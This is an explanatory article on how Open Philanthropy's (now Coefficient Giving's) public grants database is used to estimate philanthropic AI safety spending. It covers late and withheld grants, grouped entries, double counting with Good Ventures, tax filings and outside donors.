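# Open Philanthropy's public grants database as the main source for AI safety spending totals

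## The funder and its public record of grants

Open Philanthropy is a grantmaking organisation that has directed money to AI safety since 2015. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. For years it kept a public database of its grants, and most published estimates of philanthropic spending on AI safety are based on adding up the AI grants in that database for a given year.

Totals calculated from the database can fall well short of what the funder reports. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (McAleese, 2023) gives a widely cited figure of about $64 million for 2024, which McAleese added after publishing the post in July 2023. Coefficient Giving's 2026 post, *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, gives $168 million for the same year, about 2.6 times as much. The two figures don't cover quite the same things, so both could be correct.

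Still, a donor who knows only one of the two figures could misjudge how neglected AI safety is. Coefficient Giving (2025) chooses its causes partly by neglectedness, which it measures by how much philanthropic money a cause already attracts. AI safety looks much more neglected by that measure if the donor uses the lower figure rather than the higher one.

### From GiveWell Labs to Coefficient Giving

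Open Philanthropy began inside GiveWell, which researches charities (mostly in global health) and recommends those where it expects a donation to do the most good. In 2011 GiveWell launched GiveWell Labs, a research arm open to giving opportunities of any form in any sector. According to Open Philanthropy's later account, GiveWell Labs then teamed up with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the software company Asana. GiveWell's researchers could help Good Ventures decide where to give its money. In 2013 the staff began to look beyond global health, at scientific research and at global catastrophic risks (GCR), the funder's category for AI, biosecurity and related work.

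GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014. GiveWell explained that August that the project was "currently only a brand", and that the people working on it formally belonged to either GiveWell or Good Ventures. According to GiveWell (2017), the project became independent in June 2017. The new organisation was a limited liability company, which, according to Coefficient Giving, allowed it to support recipients other than 501(c)(3) organisations, the main class of tax-exempt charity in the United States.

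The "open" in Open Philanthropy's name meant both openness to many causes and an unusual degree of transparency. In the early years, staff published notes from nearly every conversation they had with experts and wrote candidly about the possible downsides of new hires. Coefficient Giving acknowledges in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) that this "didn't scale well" as the organisation grew. The grants database is consistent with that early practice of disclosure, and it lasted much longer than the conversation notes.

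The Open Philanthropy Project named risks from artificial intelligence as a priority cause in March 2015, when few other philanthropists took an interest in the subject. By that August, it had made a grant of more than $1 million for AI safety research.

For most of its history, the organisation described itself as outsourced staff for Good Ventures, which still supplies most of the money it directs. By November 2025 it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion across all causes. But it had also begun to raise and direct money from other donors, and many outsiders still confused Open Philanthropy with Good Ventures. This was a large part of the case for a new name, which it announced on 18 November 2025.

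When Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving, it turned its programmes, until then internal divisions, into funds. A fund is a pool of money for one cause, such as Navigating Transformative AI, to which other donors can contribute alongside Good Ventures. Each fund now has its own page and featured grants, whereas the programmes had all shared what Coefficient Giving calls "one centralized database". Spending estimates made before the change draw on that database.

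### What an entry contains

The old database displayed a table with one row per entry and five columns: the grant's title, the organisation that received it, the focus area, the amount and the date. The database gives each grant a single focus area. AI had its own, Potential Risks from Advanced AI, which the website's menu placed under Global Catastrophic Risks, next to Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness, Forecasting, and Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building.

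Without a filter, the table showed grants for every cause the organisation supported. On one page of 25 entries from 2025, three had the AI label. The others included grants for farm animal welfare in Peru, a malaria vaccine and research on more humane ways of catching wild fish. Visitors could select the AI focus area to hide all or almost all of the other grants.

The 2015 grant to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, is a good example. The first four fields below follow Open Philanthropy's database entry. The date comes from the foundation Good Ventures' page on the same grant, *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction*.

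| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Grant title | Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction |
| Recipient | Future of Life Institute |
| Focus area | Potential Risks from Advanced AI |
| Amount (US dollars) | 1,186,000 |
| Date | August 2015 |

Each grant has its own focus area, so a recipient can have grants under several. FLI has five other grants in the table, all for general support under Global Catastrophic Risks, totaling $726,000. A total for the AI focus area includes the first grant but leaves out these five. Whether they should be left out depends on how much of FLI's general work one considers AI safety, and the table has no column for estimating that share.

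In January 2015 FLI held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI, after which Elon Musk announced a gift of $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. FLI invited proposals and planned to spend about $6 million of the gift on the best of them. According to Open Philanthropy, its staff read applications as they came in, decided that $6 million would leave promising work unfunded, and told FLI around May to expect at least $1 million more. Its representatives then sat in on the review panel in late June. They chose $1,186,000, the grant recorded in that one row, because it would let FLI fund every proposal the panel had put in the strongest group. The combined money funded 37 projects out of nearly 300 applications, in fields ranging from computer science to law and economics.

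The table's five fields leave out the reasoning behind a grant. For the FLI grant, a separate write-up, GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), gives the reasons for the grant and the staff's reservations about it. It also lists social ties between staff and applicants, including a research institute's director who shared a house with two GiveWell analysts. An analyst who works from the table alone sees only a name, a label, a sum and a month. The table also omits the length of a grant. FLI's proposals ran for one, two or three years, so some of the researchers' spending must have fallen after 2015, but the table lists the whole $1,186,000 under August 2015.

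A row does not always correspond to one grant. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* lists one amount, $2,381,609, and one award date, May 2024, for what its text describes as two grants. (MATS is a programme that pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with mentors.) This does not affect the spending total, but a count of rows would miss one grant. The database also covered contracts and investments. Its introduction, which DataHub's *Open Philanthropy Grants* reproduces, refers to "grants, contracts, and investments we have recommended". "Recommended" is accurate because Open Philanthropy chose the grants and Good Ventures paid for most of them.

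Some rows in the table were incomplete. In November 2025, one page of 25 Open Philanthropy entries, filtered by the AI focus area, included a University of Texas grant with no amount and a set of competition prizes with no recipient. The missing amount is the bigger problem for calculating totals, because a spreadsheet will usually treat it as zero.

The grants on the same page vary widely in size. The smallest is $18,548, for a dashboard that tracks the biological capabilities of AI systems, and the largest is $5,423,018, for an AI governance programme at the University of Oxford. The 24 amounts add up to about $27.9 million, and the three largest make up 47 per cent of that. One page is a small sample, but if it is at all typical, a yearly total depends heavily on a few big grants. Omitting one or two of the largest can lower the total by millions of dollars, while omitting a dozen small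 ones hardly changes it. This matters because some grants enter the database late or not at all.

The database had a download link for a CSV file, a plain-text table that any spreadsheet program can open. DataHub, a site where people share data sets, kept a 338-kilobyte copy with the same five columns as the web page, with amounts stored as numbers and dates as dates. Anyone with the file can calculate a yearly total in a few minutes by filtering on the focus area, grouping the rows by year and adding up the amounts. Good Ventures offered a similar download of its own list, which overlaps heavily with Open Philanthropy's.

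### What the totals count

In most of these estimates, "AI safety spending" means spending on work on catastrophic risks from advanced AI, meaning systems well beyond those that existed when the funding began. It mostly excludes work on fairness, privacy, disinformation or the effects of AI on jobs, though some people might call that safety too. This narrow sense matches the funder's own priorities. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, by the funder's chief executive, Alexander Berger, and its president, Emily Oehlsen, names three kinds of danger that particularly concern them: extreme misuse, such as the design of biological weapons; humans losing control of AI agents; and change so rapid that institutions can't cope and security threats follow. Because Berger and Oehlsen lead the funder, their essay is close to an official definition.

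The term covers a narrow set of risks but many kinds of work. Besides laboratory research on AI models, the AI focus area included grants of $240,597 for a project on export controls for AI chips, $615,000 for cryptographic methods of auditing AI systems, and $3.6 million for research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on trends in AI and their impacts. An estimate of *technical* AI safety spending ought to leave out at least some of these, so a reader comparing two estimates should check whether each one measures technical work or all AI safety work.

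Open Philanthropy also funds field-building, meaning training, fellowships, courses and events intended to bring people into AI safety work. Berger and Oehlsen call this "capacity" and treat it as one of the three parts of their strategy, because they think the field has too few people and institutions for the speed at which AI is developing. The staff who recommended the FLI grant in 2015 already saw it as a chance for "early-stage field-building". That grant has the AI label, but the 2024 MATS grant is listed under Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building, so a sum over the AI focus area includes some field-building and omits some.

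The FLI grant is also an early case of regranting, in which a funder gives money to another organisation or fund that then makes its own grants. FLI combined Open Philanthropy's $1,186,000 with Musk's money and distributed the total to researchers. Both Open Philanthropy and FLI can truthfully report giving that $1,186,000 to AI safety research, so an analyst who adds FLI's 2015 awards to Open Philanthropy's 2015 grants counts it twice. This mistake is easy to make in any estimate that combines several funders, because each row in the database records only the first recipient.

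McAleese's $64 million is a database total, a yearly sum that an outside analyst computes from published entries. The $168 million is a funder-stated total, which the funder announces from its internal records. Anyone with the CSV file can check a database total row by row, dispute the choice of focus areas and redo the sum, but the total will miss any grant that isn't in the file. The funder can include everything it has committed, published or not, but outsiders have only its description of what it counted. For 2024, that description is a single phrase, "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding work". Coefficient Giving gives $351 million for 2025 on the same basis and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It provides no list of grants for any of the three figures.

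## Which grants are published and which are not

Open Philanthropy did not publish every grant it made. Some grants appeared in the database months after approval, and it withheld others permanently. An analyst who computes a total before the late grants appear will miss both kinds, and the database does not show that grants are missing or which ones will be added later.

### From approval to publication

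Until 2025, approving a grant didn't automatically put it in the database. According to Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages*, staff first considered whether to publish a page for the grant. If they decided to, the communications team drafted a description of the grant and the reasons for it. The grant investigator, the staff member responsible for assessing the proposal, then reviewed the draft, sometimes asked for edits, and approved it. The investigator could also send it to the grantee, who sometimes suggested corrections, before the page went online.

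Some pages show signs of this procedure. On a page about Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, Open Philanthropy says that the investigator reviewed the text but did not write it, and that Rethink Priorities staff reviewed it before publication.

This division of labour was newer than the database. In the early years a programme officer wrote one document that both recommended the grant internally and explained it to the public. *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* (Karnofsky 2016) reported that other staff now wrote the public version separately. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who later left it, thought the change made the organisation more efficient overall because programme officers had more time for grantmaking. But every public page now required additional staff, and the pages no longer had an internal use that might have led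 to faster publication.

A grantee could ask Open Philanthropy to delay publishing a grant, for example until the grantee had sent out a press release or built a website for the project. Backlogs on the communications team also sometimes delayed publication. Open Philanthropy described its database as a list of grant pages, so a grant probably did not appear in the database until its page was published.

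The purchase of Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, is a well-known case of the backlog. Open Philanthropy committed most of the money in November 2021 so that a charity could use the house for workshops and conferences, and the sale went through in April 2022. When the purchase became controversial, the grant still had no page. The staff member who had investigated it said Open Philanthropy aimed to publish grants within three months of the first payment, but many older ones, including this one, were still waiting. It wasn't an AI research grant, but the published procedure doesn't treat AI grants differently.

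### Reasons for withholding a grant

Open Philanthropy gave three reasons for not publishing a grant, in a list it didn't present as complete:

- Safety: some grantees live in countries whose governments have a history of targeting people who run charitable projects.
- Impact: some grantees work on contentious political issues, and their opponents could use information about the work to prepare against it.
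- Privacy: some grantees ask Open Philanthropy not to publish.

Safety and privacy can be concerns in any cause, but the impact reason applies especially to AI policy, because much of that work is meant to change what governments and companies do. Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated many of these grants, defines AI governance in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* as the norms, policies, laws, politics and institutions that will affect how AI turns out for society. He wrote that Open Philanthropy wanted to support "practice and influence" as well as research, meaning work that makes companies and governments more likely to adopt good ideas. People who dislike those ideas will try to stop them, while a grant for studying the inner workings of a neural network, for example, seldom meets such opposition.

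A database row that shows only a grant's recipient, amount and date can still help an opponent. Suppose a group receives $2 million in January to campaign for a state law on testing AI models. A company that opposes the law could learn from the row who was about to campaign and roughly how much they could spend, perhaps months before the vote. Karnofsky had this kind of problem in mind when he wrote that these details could themselves be sensitive. Publishing them might reveal tactics on a contested issue or expose staff to harassment.

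He also worried about misinterpretation. For example, he wrote that working on AI risk could make Open Philanthropy look anti-technology and alarmist to some people, and technology-obsessed and overconfident to others. Technical grants can give either impression, so this concern isn't limited to policy work.

The database does include AI policy grants, including one for a project on export controls for AI chips, one of the most contentious subjects in AI policy. Muehlhauser's post, from around the end of 2020, has a footnote listing all the grants Open Philanthropy had made by then at least partly for their effect on AI governance, with a link to each grant's public page. Taken literally, this means Open Philanthropy had published all its AI governance grants up to that point, but Muehlhauser may have left out any that his colleagues had decided to withhold. Either way, the list is several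 years old, and AI policy has become much more contested since.

### Grouped grants, contracts and unnamed individuals

Open Philanthropy sometimes put many similar grants on one page and gave a single total. Its University Organizer Fellowship paid people who ran or supported student groups on topics such as effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and carry out the most effective ways to do good. Open Philanthropy lists these grants, made between 2022 and 2024, as one sum of about $5,873,322. Good Ventures' page *Support for Career Development and Transitions* also gives one total, $5,041,645, for grants over the same period to people pursuing careers that could reduce global catastrophic risks.

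These entries include the full amount but don't break it down by year. An analyst who assigns each entry to one year has to count the whole $5 million for career development in that year, although the funder spread it over three. An even split would be about $1.7 million a year, but the summary doesn't give enough information to check whether the actual split was close to even. A grouped page that covers new grants as they come in can also raise the total for a year the analyst has already counted. Good Ventures updated the career development page in October 2024.

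A grant supports a recipient's work, whereas under a contract the funder buys a service. Open Philanthropy sometimes published contracts with a "grant-like" purpose, such as research on a priority topic, but did not publish other contracts. (Another version of the policy page omits the paragraph on contracts.) The published contracts include two on AI. One paid Rethink Priorities $612,185 for research on AI governance, which Open Philanthropy hoped would inform its own grantmaking in AI policy. The other paid Rice, Hadley, Gates and Manuel, a consulting firm, $25,000 to explore possible projects on AI accident risk and technology competition. Both pages carry the AI label and a note that the organisation typically does not publish contractor agreements.

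Whether a piece of AI governance research appears in a total can depend on whether it was funded by a grant or a contract. If Open Philanthropy had followed its usual practice and not published its contract with Rethink Priorities, the AI focus area would have omitted $612,185 of research. The number of similar contracts it left unpublished is unknown. Someone who wants to count only grants must find and exclude the published contracts.

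In 2023, Open Philanthropy stopped naming the recipients of grants to individuals in most cases and removed names from some older pages, but it kept the amount and the focus area. One AI entry, for example, gives a total of $113,372 for unnamed people pursuing work and study related to AI risk. Removing the names doesn't change the sum, but it makes double counting harder to detect, because an analyst who combines several funders' lists can no longer check whether two of them include the same person for the same project.

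The amount in that entry changed in March 2023, and the amount for the Rethink Priorities contract changed a year earlier. Analysts who download the database at different times can therefore get slightly different totals from the same rows.

### How the policy changed

Before September 2016, Open Philanthropy generally published an in-depth write-up of each grant, including its hopes and reservations. It made exceptions to save staff time or because a grantee might be uncomfortable with what the staff wanted to share. Open Philanthropy was also glad to have some short write-ups that were only meant to save time, because a short write-up of a sensitive grant would then not look extremely unusual.

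In his post, Karnofsky said that detailed write-ups would no longer be the default. Staff would still write at length about grants that were interesting or representative of their strategy. For most of the others, the database would give the date, amount and recipient, with a link to the focus area to show the wider goal the grant served. Karnofsky also wanted to use the word "transparency" less and talk about "openness" and "information sharing" instead, because "transparency" suggested that the organisation disclosed everything.

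This had little effect on spending totals because Open Philanthropy published fewer long explanations but still listed most grants. The post's policy on sensitive grants does affect totals. Open Philanthropy would generally delay publishing even basic information about such a grant "until and unless" it had settled on a good way of communicating about it, though Karnofsky expected these cases to be rare. The delay had no time limit, so a grant could go unlisted for a year or forever, and staff might not know which when they made it.

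He added in a footnote that some grants were outside the database's scope, for example when staff advised Good Ventures on giving outside Open Philanthropy's focus areas. An analyst interested in everything the staff influenced would miss these grants, even though they are neither late nor withheld.

Under the procedure in force until 2025, Open Philanthropy said it published "almost all" of its grants. The current policy dates from November 2025, when the organization changed its name to Coefficient Giving. *Our Process for Publishing Grants* explains that each fund now has its own database, with the "vast majority" of the grants the fund has ever made. Entries typically appear within a few months of the grant, unless the funder is waiting for the grantee to announce it. Coefficient Giving still groups some entries and occasionally publishes contracts. Its reasons for withholding grants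 are much the same as before: a risk to a grantee's safety or privacy, or a serious loss of effectiveness, "especially if they’re operating in sensitive political or legal environments". It calls these cases rare.

"Vast majority" is a little weaker than "almost all", but the difference is weak evidence of a change in practice. The funder may have published a smaller share of its grants by late 2025, or someone may just have reworded the page. Neither phrase comes with a number, and it is unclear whether the share refers to grants or to dollars.

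In mid-2025 the funder stopped writing summary pages, which it had produced for most grants since 2012. New entries may well appear faster as a result, since a grant without a summary should take less time to publish. But the summaries were often the only public account of what a grant paid for. Without one, an analyst who wants to know whether a grant to a university centre paid for AI safety research has to guess from the title or ask the centre.

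### Late grants and withheld grants in a yearly total

Late and withheld entries both lower spending totals, but the effect of a late entry is temporary. Analysts group grants by the date of the grant rather than the date of publication, so a late entry is added to the total for the year the grant was made. Late entries affect the most recent year most, because its grants have had the least time to be published. Withheld grants can be missing from any year, and they stay missing permanently.

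To illustrate both effects, suppose a funder makes 100 grants a year, worth $80 million in total. It is willing to publish 96 of them, worth $500,000 each, but withholds the other four, which are policy grants of $8 million each. When an analyst downloads the database in January, 24 of the smaller grants from the year just ended are still in the backlog.

| Invented example: grants from one year | Number | Amount |
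|---|---:|---:|
| All grants made | 100 | $80 million |
| In the database the following January | 72 | $36 million |
| In the database after the backlog clears | 96 | $48 million |
| Withheld for good | 4 | $32 million |

The analyst would see $48 million for each earlier year and $36 million for the latest, and might report that funding had fallen by a quarter when it hadn't changed. A year later the apparent fall would have disappeared, but the total for every year would still be $32 million too low. This funder could truthfully say that it publishes almost all of its grants, since 96 per cent of them are in the database, but those grants account for only 60 per cent of the money.

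Invented numbers can't show that Open Philanthropy publishes most of its grants but a much smaller share of its dollars. The grants it withholds may be small, particularly where an individual has asked for privacy. But its published AI grants vary enough in size that this is a serious possibility. If it had withheld the three largest grants on the page of AI entries from November 2025, a reader would still have seen 21 of the 24 amounts, or 88 per cent, but only about half of the dollars.

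Delays in publishing grants can make a recent year's total too low. About two months before the end of 2024, an analyst added up that year's technical AI safety grants and concluded that funding had dropped since 2022. An Open Philanthropy employee replied that the year wasn't over and that some approved grants were not yet on the website, so the 2024 total wasn't comparable with those of earlier years.

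An analyst can measure how much spending is published late by downloading the database again after a year or two and checking how much the total for an old year has grown. This doesn't work for withheld grants, which never appear. If the funder withholds a steady share of its money, the totals are too low but the trend is about right. If it has moved towards contentious policy work and withholds a larger share of that work than of its other grants, the database will also understate how fast spending has grown. The funder's own totals give some idea of how much is missing, though they don't separate withheld grants from late ones.

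### The debate over openness

Karnofsky argued for sharing less partly because explaining decisions publicly took so much time. Two blog posts on why AI risk was a good cause for a philanthropist took him more than 70 hours, plus the time of many colleagues, and still only outlined the reasoning. The benefit was small, because readers who lacked the full context seldom sent useful criticism, and most of what helped came from specialists. He contrasted Open Philanthropy with GiveWell, which exists to advise the public and so needs to show its reasoning. Open Philanthropy's job was to give money away well, and he thought it could share the big picture without explaining every decision.

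The time it takes to write about grants is a reasonable argument against long write-ups, but it hardly justifies leaving a grant out of the database, because entering a recipient, an amount and a date takes a few minutes. To justify an omission, the funder has to rely on the harm that publication might do to the grantee or the work.

Many of Open Philanthropy's critics come from within effective altruism, and they mostly want it to publish more of its reasoning. They point out that GiveWell publishes detailed analyses, has changed its estimates and even dropped programmes after outside criticism, and is still widely trusted. They think a single paragraph is too little for a grant of several million dollars. Some suggest a compromise, such as publishing parts of the grantee's application, which would require almost no extra work from the funder. Defenders reply that published analyses attract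 minor objections, which staff then feel obliged to answer. But saying little did not prevent controversy over the purchase of Wytham Abbey, which people argued about at length before Open Philanthropy had published even a summary.

The funder is open about its grants by the standards of other very rich donors. In *Legacy Foundations Love Listing Out Their Grants. Billionaire Givers?* (2024), Michael Kavate, a journalist who covers philanthropy, puts Good Ventures in the most open of six groups, alongside the Gates Foundation. Several of the other donors publish no list. Kavate also explains that a list alone is not enough, because outsiders cannot always check it. A private foundation must name its grantees in its tax filings, so outsiders can check its list against them, though only a few years later. A donor who gives through a limited liability company or a donor-advised fund (an account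 at a charity from which the donor recommends gifts) can disclose as much or as little as they like. Donors can also take a voluntary list down. Kavate found that Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy of Laura and John Arnold, had taken its database offline, which a spokesperson attributed to infrequent use.

The political argument has sharpened since then. Mizell (2026), in *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push*, reported for Fox News that critics accuse groups with ties to Moskovitz of a coordinated campaign to shape AI policy through fear. Two days later, Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, reported in the *Washington Examiner* that allies of the AI company Anthropic back organisations that warn about AI's harms. The funder could fairly cite such coverage as the hostile attention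 Karnofsky expected in 2016, but it also strengthens the case for disclosure. Voters and legislators have good reason to want to know who pays for advocacy about a law, and a grant that a reporter uncovers will probably look worse than one the funder listed itself.

For spending totals, Coefficient Giving could avoid much of this conflict by publishing the combined value of its withheld AI grants once a year, without naming any grantee. Analysts could then correct their totals, and an opponent would learn very little about any one grant as long as the number covered several.

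## Grants paid by Good Ventures and by other donors

Open Philanthropy's staff investigated proposals and recommended amounts for the grants in its database, but a separate legal entity usually paid them, most often one funded by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. This matters when adding up AI safety spending, because the database lists recommended grants while tax filings report payments, and neither covers all the spending Open Philanthropy directs.

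### Who recommends and who pays

According to Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures had no employees and relied on Open Philanthropy's staff for research and recommendations. This is consistent with Good Ventures Foundation's *Form 990-PF*, the annual return for US private foundations, for July 2022 to June 2023. It lists no staff and four unpaid officers and directors, who each averaged one hour a week. With so little capacity to assess proposals, the foundation presumably accepts most of Open Philanthropy's recommendations, but the money and the final decision are legally its own. Accordingly, Open Philanthropy wrote in its call for AI governance proposals, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, that strong applications "might be funded by Good Ventures".

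Coefficient Giving lists Good Ventures Foundation as a payer of grants, along with Coefficient Giving Advisors (a public charity), the Coefficient Giving Action Fund (a social welfare organisation) and donor-advised funds. Most of the staff work for Coefficient Giving LLC and Coefficient Giving Research, which don't make grants.

The usual payer has also changed. In an older description that LittleSis quotes, Open Philanthropy usually sent its recommendations to a donor-advised fund called the Open Philanthropy Project fund, which the Silicon Valley Community Foundation hosted. Most of that fund's money came from Tuna and Moskovitz, but other donors also contributed. The database has no column for the payer, so it doesn't show which of these entities made a given AI grant.

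### One grant in two lists

In November 2022 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that does technical research and field-building, received a grant for general support. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* gives the amount as $5,160,000 and the focus area as Potential Risks from Advanced AI. Good Ventures also lists a $5,160,000 grant to the Center for general support, in an entry that begins "Open Philanthropy recommended". Both entries record the same grant, since Good Ventures' tax return shows only one payment of that size to the Center.

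Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* lists the Center's next grant as $4,025,729, dated April 2023. Open Philanthropy also describes this grant, in almost identical language, except that it calls the earlier money "our November 2022 support" and Good Ventures calls it Open Philanthropy's.

| Grant to the Center for AI Safety | Open Philanthropy's database | Good Ventures' list | Both lists added | Actually paid |
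|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| November 2022 | $5,160,000 | $5,160,000 | $10,320,000 | $5,160,000 |
| April 2023 | $4,025,729 | $4,025,729 | $8,051,458 | $4,025,729 |
| Total | $9,185,729 | $9,185,729 | $18,371,458 | $9,185,729 |

An analyst who added together the grant lists of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, as if they were separate funders, would count the Center's funding twice, along with that of nearly every other grantee. The simplest way to avoid this is to use only one list.

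Good Ventures' list is not much use for checking Open Philanthropy's either, because it repeats the same categories as well as the same amounts. For example, the entry *EA Funds — Operating Expenses (2025)* combines two grants worth $602,000 and places them in Open Philanthropy's focus area of Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building. If Open Philanthropy has put a grant in a questionable category, Good Ventures' list will probably have it in the same one.

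### What Good Ventures' tax filings add

The tax return is a better check because Good Ventures Foundation has to list the grants it pays, including any that Open Philanthropy withholds from the database. If an analyst matched the two records line by line, the payments left over would include withheld grants, grants not yet added to the database, and any that the foundation made without Open Philanthropy's recommendation.

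The return for the year to June 2023 confirms that the foundation itself pays for a good deal of AI work. Besides the two grants to the Center for AI Safety, it lists $1,250,000 to the Alignment Research Center for research on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend) and $1,533,869 to the Center for a New American Security for AI policy and governance. It also lists $2,123,236 for the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley.

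Matching database entries to the return would take some work, since the return lists the organisation that legally received the money, which may not be the one that used it. Longterm Wiki's *Centre for the Governance of AI — Compute Strategy Workshop* preserves a database entry that lists the Centre for the Governance of AI as the recipient of $50,532. The return lists the Centre for Effective Altruism as the recipient of $50,532 for a workshop on compute governance. It also lists Rethink Priorities as the recipient of $1,960,000 for the work of Epoch, a group that tracks trends in AI. Searching the return for the exact amount would find the workshop grant, which a search for "Centre for the Governance of AI" would miss.

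The dates also differ because the foundation's financial year ends in June, as the list of returns in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* shows. The Center for AI Safety's two grants therefore fall in one return, while the database counts the first towards 2022 and the second towards 2023. ProPublica's list runs to the year ending June 2024, so it covers only the first half of 2024, the year for which published estimates of AI safety spending disagree widely.

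Grants that last several years cause a larger mismatch. Suppose the foundation awards $9 million in three equal yearly payments. The database would show $9 million in the first year, but three successive returns would show $3 million each. In the year to June 2023, Good Ventures Foundation recorded about $369 million of grants in its accounts, for all causes, but paid out about $321 million. Its promised but unpaid grants rose from $141 million to $188 million over the same year. When the foundation promises money faster than it pays it out, a total based on payments will be lower than one based on awards, even if both are complete.

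The return describes each payment's purpose in a few words and doesn't assign it a focus area. It lists four payments for "general support", totaling about $26.7 million, to the RAND Corporation, a large policy research institute. RAND studies many subjects, and the return doesn't show how much of the money, if any, was for AI. An analyst would have to look up the grants in the database to learn which focus area the funder assigned them, and couldn't do so for any grants withheld from it.

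Open Philanthropy stopped naming most individual recipients in its database in 2023, but the foundation's tax return for that year lists people who received scholarships, including some under an "AI Fellows Program". An analyst combining several funders' lists could use those names to check for double counting. Contracts are harder to trace because the return lists only the five highest-paid contractors. One of them, Rethink Priorities, received $690,000 for "project consulting" on an unstated subject.

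The return also omits grants from the other payers. *Our structure and leadership*, from an earlier version of Good Ventures' website, describes the site as a joint presentation of the foundation, the investment firm Good Ventures LLC, and the Open Philanthropy Project fund, which is a donor-advised fund. A grant could therefore appear on Good Ventures' list but not on the foundation's return because the donor-advised fund had paid it. The foundation reported no distributions that year to any donor-advised fund it could advise, so the return doesn't include that fund's grants even as a lump sum.

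The foundation's return may also omit political work. The foundation answered "No" when asked whether it had paid for attempts to influence legislation, but the Action Fund can support such attempts. According to Grantable's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*, which draws on tax data, the fund made 29 grants worth $16.8 million in 2024, and grantees may use the money for research, public education or lobbying. Grantable doesn't report how much went to AI. If the Action Fund paid for much AI advocacy, the foundation's return would understate the funder's AI policy spending in particular.

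### Money from other donors

In its review of 2024, Open Philanthropy called its grants database "almost totally redundant" with Good Ventures' and "an increasingly inaccurate picture of our overall work", and said it might drop the database. The database generally left out grants that staff had advised other donors to make, because Open Philanthropy didn't want to take undue credit for those grants or have people confuse them with Good Ventures' own.

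The database omits grants that outside donors paid on Open Philanthropy's advice, whether or not they are sensitive. A university group's grant from such a donor would be missing even if the group was happy to announce it.

Donors other than Good Ventures accounted for about 15 per cent of the funds Open Philanthropy raised or directed across all causes in 2024. Coefficient Giving later said it had directed over $100 million from these donors that year. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), this amount more than doubled in 2025, to over $200 million of a total of more than $1 billion. That is roughly a fifth, if both amounts are close to these round numbers.

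The 15 per cent covers money "raised or directed", so it is not quite the share of 2024 grants missing from the database. Open Philanthropy's first pooled fund, the Lead Exposure Action Fund, raised $104 million in 2024, some of it from Good Ventures, to spend over four years. If the 15 per cent includes outside donors' contributions to that fund, some of that money had not yet been granted by the end of the year.

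These figures also don't show how much of the outside money went to AI. Open Philanthropy doesn't break that money down by cause, so we can't assume that AI received 15 per cent of it, or that AI totals are 15 per cent too low. The lead fund was the only pooled fund Open Philanthropy launched in 2024, so outside money for AI probably came mostly through advice on individual grants. It had recommended "tens of millions of dollars" of such grants to dozens of donors, across nearly all its causes. Even a small share for AI could matter. If the total were $40 million and a quarter of it went to AI, the database would be missing $10 million, about a sixth of McAleese's $64 million figure for 2024.

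Outside donors can also affect the trend. Suppose Good Ventures gives an AI safety group $2 million one year, and the next year Coefficient Giving finds another donor to give the $2 million instead. The group's income hasn't changed, but the database shows a $2 million fall. Coefficient Giving now prepares "menus" of possible grants for donors who want to choose for themselves, and also in areas where it thinks a wider range of funders is especially important. That work would naturally lead other donors to replace some of Good Ventures' money, although Coefficient Giving doesn't say how often this happens.

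These donors' own records may not supply the missing information. Liz Givens, the funder's director of partnerships, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that they are mostly individuals who don't necessarily want to build a whole foundation. A donor without a foundation files no foundation return and, as Kavate notes, needn't disclose gifts made through a donor-advised fund.

### Whether the listings by fund include other donors

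Each fund's page names the donors who agree to be named. Neither Coefficient Giving nor any other source has made clear whether the grant listings that replaced the central database in November 2025 include grants paid for with those donors' money.

The listings probably include at least some money from other donors. Coefficient Giving intends each fund to pool money from several donors, and it describes a fund's database as covering the vast majority of the grants that fund has made. It would be odd to list only Good Ventures' share of each pooled grant. The listings may leave out grants that a donor picks from a custom menu, because the donor makes those decisions outside the pool and the funder's old worry about taking undue credit still applies.

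If the new listings include pooled money and the old database left it out, an AI total could rise after November 2025 without any increase in giving. Including pooled money would also create a new risk of double counting, since a donor to the Navigating Transformative AI fund might publish the same contribution in its own list.

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* bases its figures for Coefficient Giving on the public grants of two funds, Navigating Transformative AI and Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities, and notes that the total of nonpublic grants is unknown. Researchers could look for grants paid by other donors by comparing a fund's recent entries with Good Ventures' list. A grant that was still missing from Good Ventures' list after a year or more on the fund's list would be a good candidate, though Good Ventures might have been slow to add it.

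## How AI safety grants are labelled and how the labels have changed

Filtering the database by the label Potential Risks from Advanced AI misses any AI safety grant that Open Philanthropy filed under another heading, because each entry shows only one focus area. Some of these grants are very large. BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, received $25,649,888 over three years in June 2025, and Good Ventures lists the grant under Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building. That is almost as much as the $27.9 million total for the whole page of AI entries from November 2025.

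### AI safety work under other labels

Most of the AI safety money that the filter misses is probably labelled as capacity building. According to Open Philanthropy's *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building*, this focus area aims to get more people working to prevent global catastrophes and to help them succeed, especially in biosecurity and advanced AI. Many AI safety fellowships, courses and conferences fit that description.

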